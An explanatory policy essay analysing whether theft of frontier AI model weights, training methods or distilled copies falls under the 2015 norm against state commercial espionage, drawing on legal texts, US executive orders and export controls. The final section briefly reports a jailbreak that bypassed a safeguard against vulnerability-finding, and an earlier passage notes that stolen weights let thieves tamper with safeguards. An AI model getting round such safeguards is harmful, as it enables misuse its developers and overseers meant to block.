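# Whether the theft of a frontier AI model can count as commercial espionage

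## What the norm against commercial espionage forbids, and what stealing a frontier model means

In commercial espionage, a state, or someone acting for it, secretly takes business information to give companies a competitive advantage. In security espionage, a state secretly collects information for defense, intelligence or foreign policy. States accept that all of them may practice security espionage. Since 2015, however, the United States, China and the rest of the G20, the group of the largest economies, have held that states should neither conduct nor knowingly support commercial espionage. Diplomats call this commitment a norm, a shared expectation about how states behave.

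The distinction is easy to apply to things with one obvious use, such as a war plan that helps an army or a pricing strategy that helps a competitor. An advanced AI model is harder to classify because the same files can power a company's product and an intelligence service's system. Whether stealing such a model could fall under the norm depends on what the thief takes and exactly what the governments promised.

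### What a thief can take

RAND, an American research organization, uses the term "frontier model" for a model at least as capable as the best that exist when its developer builds it. A model loses the label as better ones appear. The core of any such model is its weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run and modify the model without asking the developer.

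That makes the weights unusually valuable for their size. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) explains that they condense everything expensive about building a model: the computing power, the collected and processed data, and the refinements to the algorithms. In some cases, a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) treats weight theft as a danger both to the developer's business and to a country's competitiveness, since a rival state might wipe out years of technological lead. Many of the safeguards that limit what a model will do are also in the weights or close to them, where a thief can tamper with them.

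Copying the weights is the most complete way to take a model. An intruder can do it over a network, and so can an employee with the right access.

A thief can also take the designs and training methods, including the source code, the architecture, the recipes for preparing data, the layout of the computing clusters, and the results of failed experiments. None of this is a working model, so the recipient must still find the chips and engineers to build one, which may take many months. But the know-how remains useful for later models, while stolen weights become outdated. It is also easier to take than weights, because it can leave in photographs, notes, or the memory of someone who changes jobs.

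Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, here without the owner's permission. The copier gets those answers by sending the original model many questions through the ordinary service, and never accesses the weights. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, disclosures in February 2026 documented this practice on an industrial scale. The resulting model imitates the original but may not match it.

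### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light between then and early December 2026.

This silence is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a victim may never notice the theft. A government that does notice may prefer to keep quiet. Kohne, Kho and Turetsky (2015) pointed out in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* that Washington might not want to document its proof against China if doing so would expose intelligence sources. The defenses are not reassuring either. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, but others have made no public promise, and research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* indicates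 that AI data centers may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

The publicly known cases concern plans, methods and conversations. In the most recent, staff at OpenAI in San Francisco found an audio recorder on September 30, 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). It was plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room and hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Meetings in that room often dealt with proprietary research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. Federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting or attempting to intercept oral communications.

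OpenAI says that no weights, source code or customer data left the company, Constantin (2026) reported in mid-October in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. At that point prosecutors had alleged no motive and no direction by a foreign government. They later alleged that Alfozan had contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. By late November they were alleging that he was affiliated with the Saudi government, uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Alfozan is now out on bond, and his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case, Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi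 man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*. The law presumes him innocent. If the allegations hold up, this was an attempt to take OpenAI's plans and know-how, with a possible state connection whose purpose is still unclear.

### The commitment of September 2015

The norm grew out of years of American accusations that Chinese state hackers were taking designs and trade secrets from Western firms and passing some of them to Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five members of the Chinese military for hacking and economic espionage against six American entities in nuclear power, metals and solar products (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015, *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*). By August 2015 the United States was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from the hacking. President Xi Jinping arrived for a state visit the following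 month.

The resulting text is a single sentence in the cybersecurity section of the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015). In it, the two governments promise not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", a term that covers trade secrets and other business information that companies keep confidential. The sentence covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

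Two months later, the G20 leaders met in Antalya and adopted almost the same words for every country (Burke, 2021, *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*). Both texts are political commitments, not treaties, so a state that breaks them damages its reputation and faces whatever response other states choose.

Nearly every phrase in the sentence leaves something open. It binds governments, but not companies or private hackers. If it is to mean much, "governments" must include their armed forces and intelligence services, though Rollins and colleagues note that some observers doubted it reflected the Chinese military's intentions. At the joint press conference, Obama said Xi had told him that with 1.3 billion people he could not vouch for everyone on Chinese soil (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Obama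 accepted this. He said he could guarantee that his own government was "not sponsoring these activities" and would help enforce the law against private thieves who came to its attention, and he hoped for the same from Xi.

The phrase "conduct or knowingly support" extends the promise from a government's own officers to the people it helps. The fact sheet does not define support. Paying a hacking group or giving it targets would surely qualify, but declining to prosecute one is more doubtful. Because of the word "knowingly", a government does not break the promise if it funds a company and learns only afterwards that the company stole. The G20 version omits that word, though it is hard to tell whether anyone meant the omission to matter. Neither version addresses receiving stolen material. If an employee steals a model on his own initiative and a ministry later obtains a copy, the ministry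 has benefited from a completed theft, which would count as support only on a broad reading of the word.

"Cyber-enabled" is the phrase most likely to exclude the theft of an AI model from the norm. The negotiators had remote hacking in mind, but insiders can also steal from a frontier developer. If an intelligence service recruits an engineer who photographs documents or hides a recorder in a meeting room, the theft may fall outside the text even if its purpose is commercial. An engineer who copies weights through the company's own network is harder to classify, because the theft relies on computers but nobody broke in. The allegations against Alfozan include both kinds of conduct, since a recorder and photographs involve no hacking, while uploads to Dropbox at least use the internet.

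A state accused of running an insider could fairly point to the narrower wording of the sentence that the two governments agreed on and the G20 took up. Xi spoke more broadly in a speech in Seattle three days before the joint press conference. He said that his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form", which would cover a recruited insider, but the agreed sentence does not include that phrase. One can still argue that the means should not matter, because the company loses the same secret and the same rival gains it.

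The norm's description of the stolen property is easier to apply. Unreleased weights are confidential business information on any ordinary reading, and so are training methods a company keeps secret. Distillation fits the description less well, because the copier collects answers that the developer sells, and it is debatable whether collecting them against the developer's terms is theft.

The remaining element is the intent to provide competitive advantages, which separates forbidden spying from tolerated spying. American rules on intelligence collection also depend on purpose. The test is what the state wanted, not the damage or the result. The norm does not forbid a theft that bankrupts a company if the state wanted the technology only for its army. It does forbid a theft meant to help a carmaker, even if the carmaker never manages to use what it receives. The text does not require the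 favored companies to be from the thief's own country, although everyone seems to have assumed they would be.

The sentence does not specify whether commercial intent must be the only motive, the main one or one among several. Burke observes that neither leader explained where the line ran between hacking for security and hacking for commercial gain, and that Chinese leaders may see the theft of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, as a security matter that their promise did not cover. At the press conference the two leaders described the promise differently. Obama spoke of theft "for commercial advantage", while Xi, through an interpreter, ruled out "online theft of intellectual properties" and mentioned no purpose. Taken literally, Xi's version would forbid stealing a model for a weapons laboratory, but hardly anyone took it literally. Rollins and colleagues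 read the agreed text as China apparently accepting for the first time the American distinction between the two kinds of hacking, and Kohne and colleagues stress how hard it had been to get China to admit that a separate commercial category existed.

### Three meanings of "commercial"

People who ask whether a theft was commercial may be asking about the norm, criminal law, or how a government chooses to respond. The answers can differ for the same theft.

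A theft violates the norm if a state took part and meant to help companies. Other governments, rather than a court, decide whether both conditions are met, using evidence that they may not publish. Kohne and colleagues expected in 2015 that the agreement would succeed or fail depending on how American companies, forensic experts and agencies judged China's conduct.

The term "economic espionage" in American criminal law covers different cases from the norm. Section 1831 of the federal criminal code defines it as trade secret theft that the thief intends or knows will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ordinary trade secret theft falls under section 1832, which requires no foreign government. The norm, by contrast, forbids governments from stealing to benefit companies. An engineer who steals chip designs for a foreign army may therefore commit economic espionage under American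 law even though the army's government has not violated the norm. If he steals them for his own start-up with no government behind him, he commits a commercial crime, but the norm does not apply. Courts do separate the two offenses. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August 2026 a judge acquitted a former Google engineer of espionage but let his conviction for trade secret theft stand.

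Governments choose their responses with some freedom from both. In April 2015, months before the summit, Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of people responsible for large thefts of trade secrets "for commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain". These thefts were commercial, but the order's legal basis was a national emergency, which Obama declared over a threat to national security, foreign policy and the economy.

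The OpenAI case shows how much the three can differ. The charge that prosecutors announced in October 2026 is for intercepting conversations, not for either form of trade secret theft. The US attorney called the case "a matter of national security". In the Department of Justice announcement, the FBI director ranked the protection of American superintelligence work among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, then spoke of keeping the country's "competitive edge". Neither the charge nor these statements establish whether a state wanted the recordings in order to help companies, which is what would matter under the norm.

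## Deciding by purpose when one theft serves both commerce and security

Few governments could have accepted a norm based on what is stolen, such as a ban on taking any company secrets, because their own spies take them for reasons they consider legitimate. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, acknowledged in 2000 that the United States steals secrets from foreign corporations. *Reflections on U.S. Economic Espionage, Post-Snowden*, by the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith (2013), repeats Woolsey's three main reasons: to see how sanctions are working, to monitor dangerous dual-use technology in private hands, and to learn about bribery. A ban would end all of that. It would also put many weapon designs off limits, since companies produce them. Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence, argued in The American Interest in 2014 that military technology remains open to espionage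 even when a commercial firm develops it.

The drawback of a purpose rule is that outsiders have to infer the purpose. They may learn what a thief took and perhaps who received it, but rarely why a government wanted it. The Diplomat (2015) described the American distinction in terms of end use, meaning whether civilian industry or the national security sector (including the defense industry) applies the stolen information. End use is easier to observe, but it comes later and may not reflect the original purpose. An army may steal a design for itself and give it to a manufacturer five years later. An AI model can also serve both uses at once. Because a second copy of the weights costs almost nothing, an intelligence service and a company could start using the model in the same week.

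### The American rule and its gaps

The United States put its version of this distinction in writing in January 2014, after the former contractor Edward Snowden had revealed the reach of American electronic surveillance. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-28* (2014), agencies may collect foreign trade secrets and private commercial information only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, and not to give American companies a competitive advantage. A footnote excludes "identifying trade or sanctions violations or government influence or direction" from what counts as competitive advantage. An agency could therefore read a foreign AI lab's internal files to find out whether the lab's government controls it, even if American labs ended up better off.

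On October 7, 2022, President Biden moved PPD-28's trade secret clause, in almost the same words, into the White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022). The White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022), a memorandum issued the same day, revoked the older directive except for sections 3 and 6 and a classified annex. This removed the original clause, which was in section 1. The clause has no footnote in the order, and the order does not define "competitive advantage". Little may have changed in practice, because the order's twelve permitted objectives include understanding foreign governments and the entities they control, as well as some work on sanctions evasion.

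The order appears to still be in force, though the evidence is indirect. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, covers agencies' procedures for complying with it in a staff report, *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards for U.S. Signals Intelligence* (2025). The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, an agreement on transfers of personal data, relies on a review court that the order provides for. The framework was still operating in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participants, according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. A challenge to it is pending before the EU's highest court. None of this directly concerns trade secrets, and a president can amend or revoke an executive order at any time.

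Even if the order stands, it may not cover the theft of a model. It governs signals intelligence, the collection of electronic communications and data, so it does not cover recruiting an engineer. Its scope may be even narrower, because it matches that of PPD-28, which applied to the collection of "communications or information about communications" and exempted work to test or develop signals intelligence capabilities. Weights stored on a company's server are arguably neither communications nor information about them. Agency heads may issue guidance on what the order covers, and may classify that guidance.

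The order also leaves enforcement to the government. A civil liberties officer assesses whether each intelligence priority was designed, or is likely, to lead to forbidden collection. The director of national intelligence can disagree but must then pass both opinions to the president. The president may add permitted objectives and keep them secret if publishing them would endanger national security. A foreign company whose secrets an agency has stolen cannot use the order's complaints procedure, which covers only individuals' complaints about their own personal information.

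Officials have described the restraint more broadly. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in 2013 that the United States does not use its foreign intelligence capabilities to steal trade secrets on behalf of American companies, or give those companies what it collects, to make them more competitive or more profitable. That would cover theft through a recruited engineer. Goldsmith (2015), in *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage*, reads the statement as still allowing the United States to steal trade secrets from foreign firms, and even to give them to American firms, provided the aim is something other than competitiveness or profit.

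### Whose interests the rule serves

Michael Hayden, another former CIA director, said bluntly that the United States steals to keep its citizens free and safe, not "to make you rich". The law professor Samuel Rascoff, in *The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms*, doubts that the two goals are so easy to separate. A government may believe that enriching certain firms makes the country safer. In that case, he argues, stealing for them appears compatible with the norm as long as officials describe the purpose in security terms.

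He offers little evidence that agencies work this way. He cites a 1994 article in an intelligence journal, according to which defense contractors may receive government intelligence for a special project such as a weapon. A contractor building one weapon for one army is very different from an AI company with customers everywhere. But his argument fits frontier AI uncomfortably well. A government that regards its leading AI company as a source of national power could steal a foreign model for that company and sincerely call the theft a security measure.

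People who intend an end usually intend the means as well. If a government steals weights so that its own lab will win customers, and wants the lab to win customers so that the army will have a strong supplier, it can reasonably be said to intend both the commercial advantage and the stronger army. The 2015 sentence makes no exception for advantages that serve a further goal. The American order could more easily be read to permit such a theft, because it expressly authorizes collection that protects national security.

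American officials have long been tempted to treat the economy as a security matter. Rascoff recounts that in the Nixon years a presidential advisory board considered using intelligence to help American carmakers against their Japanese rivals, but decided against it. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, wondered what could be a national security matter if the economy was not, but gave up the idea when his senior staff objected. In the early 1990s, when the Cold War was over and some members of Congress were looking for a new use for the agency, CIA director Robert Gates told business leaders in Detroit about an officer who would give his life for his country, "but not for a company".

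Goldsmith explains the American position as a realist, someone who expects states to follow their interests. American companies lead in most technologies, so the United States would gain little by stealing for them and has much to lose when others steal from them. It therefore condemns theft for the benefit of companies but continues the kinds of spying that suit it, such as spying on trade negotiators. Goldsmith had argued in 2013 that the Chinese government and Chinese business are so closely connected that the two countries would naturally adopt different practices, and that American complaints were little more than annoyance at China for pursuing its own interests. Commenting on an American indictment, he added that he had never seen an explanation of the principle that would convince people outside the United States. If he is right, the United States should want the norm to protect frontier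 models as long as its labs lead, and a country that is behind should want models to count as security targets.

The Diplomat's *What US Experts Get Wrong About Economic Espionage* supports part of this account. American agencies collect foreign scientific and technical secrets, including companies' designs, to counter other countries' advances. Because private companies do most American research, the article infers that the government inevitably passes some of this intelligence to them. It mentions some 10,000 companies with security clearances as potential partners of the intelligence agencies, but documents no case in which an agency gave one of them a competitor's secret.

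Rascoff points out that self-interest does not fully explain the American restraint. It has lasted more than forty years, even through periods when dropping it might have been profitable, such as the contest with Japanese carmakers. Other rich countries with plenty of intellectual property to lose did not adopt it. He suggests that the CIA also wanted to avoid becoming a research department for large companies, and that its officers thought such work beneath them. George Tenet, as CIA director, gave the more practical reason that the agency would have to decide whether to help the giants, the small companies or all of them. Rascoff finds this unconvincing for Boeing, which has no important American competitor in its main business. The reason is stronger in AI, because several American labs compete at the frontier and an agency holding a stolen foreign model would have to choose among them.

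Rascoff expected the restraint to weaken as more of the work moved from the CIA to the National Security Agency, where lawyers' readings of the exceptions would matter more than field officers' pride. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the agency, has argued for dropping the restraint altogether.

Brenner, in The American Interest, found the distinction in trade law and rejected the charge that it merely serves the United States. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to protect trade secrets and to let companies prevent others from acquiring their information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". It also treats a "commercial purpose" as significant. China accepted these obligations when it joined the organization in 2001, as did Russia in 2012, and both benefit from the trading system built on them.

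WTO rules, however, generally oblige members to act only within their own territory, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) pointed out in an analysis of economic espionage. A member must therefore outlaw trade secret theft at home but may arguably commit it abroad. Brenner knew of this objection, called the result irrational and proposed changing TRIPS. The agreement does show that governments can work with the idea of a commercial purpose, which counters the claim that Americans invented the idea for their own convenience. It does not show that trade law already forbids a state from stealing a model.

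Brenner's article is less helpful on mixed purposes. He observed that Chinese and Russian officials regard all state espionage as serving the national interest, and that the United States also links its economy to its security. He warned against reading the security exception in TRIPS so broadly that it defeats the rule, since a government could then use security as an excuse to infringe any patent. But he left open whether a ban should cover dual-use technology, calling that "a fundamental issue" for the countries that would draft it.

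### Five tests for a mixed purpose

Courts often decide cases about mixed motives. Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, counts more than a thousand possible standards for judging them, of which courts commonly use only four. The choice of standard can decide a case. If an American prosecutor removes a potential juror partly because of race and partly for a legitimate reason, most state courts reject the removal if bias played any part, while most federal courts defer to the prosecutor because there was also a legitimate reason.

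A government that accuses another of violating the norm has to choose a standard too, and five are plausible.

Under a sole-purpose test, a theft is commercial only if the state's one aim was to help companies, so any genuine security aim takes the theft outside the norm. Hardly any theft of a frontier model would count as commercial, because almost every government can think of a military or intelligence use for the model.

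Under a main-purpose test, a theft is commercial if helping companies mattered more to the state than its other aims.

Under a but-for test, a theft is commercial if the state would not have carried it out without the commercial aim. *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* (Verstein, 2018) illustrates the test with a boss who fires someone both for poor work and out of prejudice. The employee wins only if the boss would not have fired them without the prejudice.

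Under the knowledge test, a theft is commercial if the people responsible knew that it would give companies a competitive advantage, whatever their motive. American law already uses a knowledge test in section 1831, although the beneficiary there is a foreign government.

The expected-effect test also leaves out the thief's state of mind. A theft is commercial if a well-informed observer at the time would have expected it to give companies a substantial competitive advantage, even if the advantage never arrives. Brenner raised a stricter possibility for trade disputes, in which the victim's government would have to show that a product made with the stolen secret had reached the market.

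Verstein identifies four common standards, including the sole-purpose, main-purpose and but-for tests. Under the remaining one, any improper motive is enough, so nearly every theft of a frontier model would count as commercial, because it would take only one official who hoped that some company would profit.

Tests that depend on motive also raise the question of whose motive to examine. An intelligence service may want a model to translate intercepted messages while an industry ministry wants it for a car company, and both may sign the same request. It is sensible to examine the decision to steal, including who asked for the theft, who approved it and what reasons they gave, but few outsiders will ever see the records of that decision.

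### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the money, effort and risk of exposure involved in stealing a model add up to 20 for a state. The state expects to gain 70 from commercial uses and 30 from security uses. These numbers are invented, and no government keeps such accounts, but they show how the tests can give different results.

Commerce is the main purpose, since its value of 70 exceeds security's 30, but it is not the sole purpose. Neither aim is a but-for purpose, because each is worth more than the theft's cost of 20 and the state would go ahead for either one alone. Under the knowledge test, the theft is commercial because the state expected its companies to gain. It is probably commercial under the expected-effect test too, if an outside observer would have made the same forecast.

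Changing the invented numbers changes the but-for answer in ways that have little to do with what the state wanted most:

| Cost of the theft | Commercial value | Security value | Main purpose | Would the state steal without the commercial value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 30 | Commercial | Yes, because 30 is more than 20 |
| 40 | 70 | 30 | Commercial | No, because 30 is less than 40 |
| 80 | 30 | 70 | Security | No, because 70 is less than 80 |

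When the cost rises from 20 to 40, commerce becomes a but-for purpose even though the state's aims have not changed. The only difference might be that the victim installed better locks. When the cost is 80, commerce is the minor aim but still decisive, because security alone would not justify the theft. Verstein makes the general point that even a tiny motive can determine the outcome if the other motive is too weak to do so alone. A but-for test would thus tend to excuse cheap thefts from careless companies, because either aim alone would justify them, and to catch expensive ones.

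The main-purpose test avoids that oddity, but officials who expect an accusation can manipulate it by writing memoranda that raise the security value from 30 to 75. The knowledge test is harder to evade, since a memorandum about military uses doesn't change what officials knew about the commercial ones. Its weakness is that it covers too much. An army would violate the norm if it stole a model for its own command systems, knowing that its contractor would learn something useful for civilian products. Governments that accept security espionage are unlikely to have agreed to that.

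### A change of test in American surveillance law

The US Congress has moved between such tests before. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, officials had to certify that collecting foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of a wiretap. Courts interpreted this as the primary purpose, which caused problems when investigators also wanted to prosecute the target. After September 11, 2001, Congress changed the words to "a significant purpose". In 2002, a special appeals court accepted that prosecution could be the main aim, as long as the government also had a genuine foreign intelligence purpose.

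A similar change would transform the norm. The invented theft, with values of 70 for commerce and 30 for security, is forbidden if security must be the primary purpose, but allowed if a significant security purpose is enough, because 30 out of 100 is surely significant. The looser rule comes very close to a sole-purpose test for commercial theft, since it forbids only thefts with no security purpose worth mentioning.

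Executive Order 14086 authorizes the collection of trade secrets "only to protect the national security" of the United States or its allies, and "only" can be read strictly or loosely. An official who reads it strictly would refuse any operation that also had a commercial aim. A looser reading would allow any operation that had a security aim, and stealing a frontier model would almost always have one.

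### Six test cases

Six hypothetical cases cover most of the ways a frontier model might be stolen. In three, the thief is a private actor, so the norm applies only if a government was involved.

A lab's theft of weights from a rival in the same country is the most clearly commercial of the six thefts. It is also the least likely to fall under the norm, unless an agency of that country helped or a foreign government was behind the lab.

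An employee who leaves with a developer's weights or training methods and founds a company abroad may be motivated by money, while the officials who later finance the company may care about its military value. In that case, what the officials knew when they offered support matters more than the employee's motive.

A private firm distills a model. A government's part may consist of money or computing power that it would have provided anyway.

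In the other three cases a state is the thief. In the first, a spy service steals a model and gives it to a private firm. The service may want the firm to build tools for it, even though the transfer looks commercial. In the second, a military steals a model for its own use. This would look like ordinary security espionage, except that a contractor with civilian customers has to install and maintain the model. In the third, an allied government steals a model for its national champion, the company it favors to lead an industry. The ally doesn't plan to use the model against the victim's country, but it may sincerely regard dependence on foreign AI as a security risk.

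The table lists the facts each test would require, assuming for the private thefts that investigators have already found that a government was involved.

| Case | Sole purpose | Main purpose | But-for purpose | Knowledge of benefit | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab in the same country | Whether the government backing the lab had any security use in mind | How that government ranked the lab's sales against its defense work | Whether it would have helped a lab with nothing to sell | Whether officials knew the model would go into products | How much business the lab stood to win |
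| Employee who founds a company abroad | Whether officials backed the company only to create a competitor | How much sales and security each weighed in the decision to back it | Whether officials would have backed it without a product | Whether they knew of the theft and of the business plan | Whether the company had the chips and staff to compete |
| Spy service supplying a private firm | Whether the service planned to use the model too | Which use the order to steal put first | Whether the service would have stolen it with no firm to supply | Whether officers knew what the firm meant to sell | Whether the firm could run the model and find customers |
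| Military taking a model for its own use | Whether the military use was a pretext | How planners ranked civilian spin-offs against military use | Whether the military would have stolen it without the spin-offs | Whether officers knew a contractor would reuse it commercially | Whether contractors with access also had civilian customers |
| Allied government helping its national champion | Whether independence from foreign suppliers was a genuine aim | Whether market share mattered more than independence | Whether the ally would have stolen it for its agencies alone | Little beyond the plan to supply the champion | How many customers the champion could take from the victim |
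| Private firm distilling a model | Whether the government behind the firm wanted the copy for itself | How it ranked its own use against the firm's sales | Whether it would have helped without the prospect of sales | Whether it knew the answers would train a competing product | How close the copy was likely to come to the original |

Most of these facts are in the files of the government that committed or backed the theft. Those in the last column are the exception, because analysts can often study a recipient's chips, staff and customers from outside. Expected effect is therefore the easiest test for other governments to apply, but it is also the furthest from the rule they agreed to in 2015, which was about intent.

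## Official statements that frontier AI is a national security asset

Outsiders seldom see the files that would show why a government stole a model, but they can read what the victim's government has published about such models. Since 2023, American officials have treated frontier AI as a security matter in executive orders, presidential memoranda, an export rule and a letter to a single company. If these documents were enough to classify a theft, every theft of a frontier model would be security espionage, regardless of the thief's motives.

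The documents vary in strength even as evidence of what the US government believes. Press statements are the weakest evidence because they bind nobody. The FBI director made one after the arrest at OpenAI, ranking the protection of AI among the country's counterintelligence priorities. A legal category is stronger evidence, because officials had to decide which models belong in it and usually attached a duty or a procedure. A control, such as a ban on sending a model abroad without a license, is the strongest. It costs companies money and may end up in court, so a government is less likely to impose one for show.

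### From a reporting duty to an export rule

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, created a legal category for powerful models called "dual-use foundation models". It covered broadly trained, widely applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights). They also had to perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

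The order used "dual-use" in an unusual sense, to mean models that would be dangerous in the hands of an army, a terrorist or a criminal. Whether a model qualified therefore depended on its capabilities, regardless of who might want it or why.

Developers of these models had to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government, along with who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models that learned mainly from biological sequence data. This legal duty fell on the owner. It did not bar developers from sending weights abroad or add a penalty for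 stealing them. According to *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026), President Trump repealed the order on his first day in office, which ended the reporting duty.

A year after the order, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25; Biden, 2024) addressed foreign espionage. According to ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the US National Security Memorandum* (2024), the memorandum used the term "frontier model" for a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments, without requiring that the system be dangerous.

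Biden also wrote that foreign states almost certainly aim to obtain American advances in AI and repurpose them "to serve their national security goals". This is the closest any American document from these years comes to a finding about the purpose of such theft, and it seems to favor a security purpose over a commercial one. But it is a forecast about foreign states in general. Biden began the same sentence by noting that these states also pursue industrial strategies to support their own AI industries, and he did not rule out that stolen technology would serve those strategies too.

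NSM-25 gave instructions only to agencies, so it imposed nothing on thieves and nothing directly on developers. Officials had 90 days to recommend changes to intelligence priorities so that agencies would spot threats to American AI sooner. The committee that reviews foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would give a foreign party access to training techniques or to "critical technical artifacts", meaning items that make powerful AI much cheaper to recreate or use. Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

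The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduced controls on model weights in the last week of Biden's presidency. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) announced controls on advanced chips and on "certain closed" model weights, meaning weights that the developer has not published. Companies would need a license to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries, with exemptions for the most trusted and a presumption of denial for China and others in the lowest tier.

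The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to repeal it. A year later the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that the department has now formally repealed it. The repeal appears to be part of a rule on chips and remote computing that took effect on November 19, 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. If the repeal covers the entire 2025 rule, it also removes the control on model weights.

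The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and wanted to keep the United States dominant in AI, partly by selling more of it, but it had not concluded that weights were harmless. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, organized around innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, has the same aim. Miller & Chevalier quote its call to export the full American "AI technology stack", including models, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The plan also calls for stricter enforcement against the diversion of chips, and for agencies to help developers guard against hackers and insiders. The White House evidently considered these export and security goals compatible. The plan is still current policy but creates no legal duties.

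### The directives of June 2026

President Trump's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a new legal category, the "covered frontier model." A model qualifies if the director of the National Security Agency determines that it passes a threshold of cyber capability in classified tests. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

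The order is in force, but outsiders cannot fully judge what it covers. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Because the threshold is classified, a foreign government could steal a model without knowing whether it met it. Although the order is about security, it states part of its policy in commercial terms, as protecting American "ingenuity and intellectual property" from theft by adversaries.

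Three days later Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is in force. It directs defense and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI, including against distillation, which the White House memorandum NSTM-4 and a House bill on model theft also address. The help, which companies may decline, can include vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats, and technical support similar to what defense contractors receive.

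### The letter that took two models offline

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed the license to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

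The Commerce Department has often used private letters of this kind, called "is-informed" letters, to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The letter rested on two legal grounds. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation comes close to the distinction in the norm, since the license requirement depends on who would use the item and for what. Of all the American measures, this letter is the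 best evidence for the view that frontier models are military goods.

Even so, officials were worried about a jailbreak rather than theft. The jailbreak bypassed the safeguard that kept Fable from finding software vulnerabilities, so a foreign military intelligence service could have exploited the model as an ordinary customer. Anthropic replied that the bypass had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company's position in an open letter.

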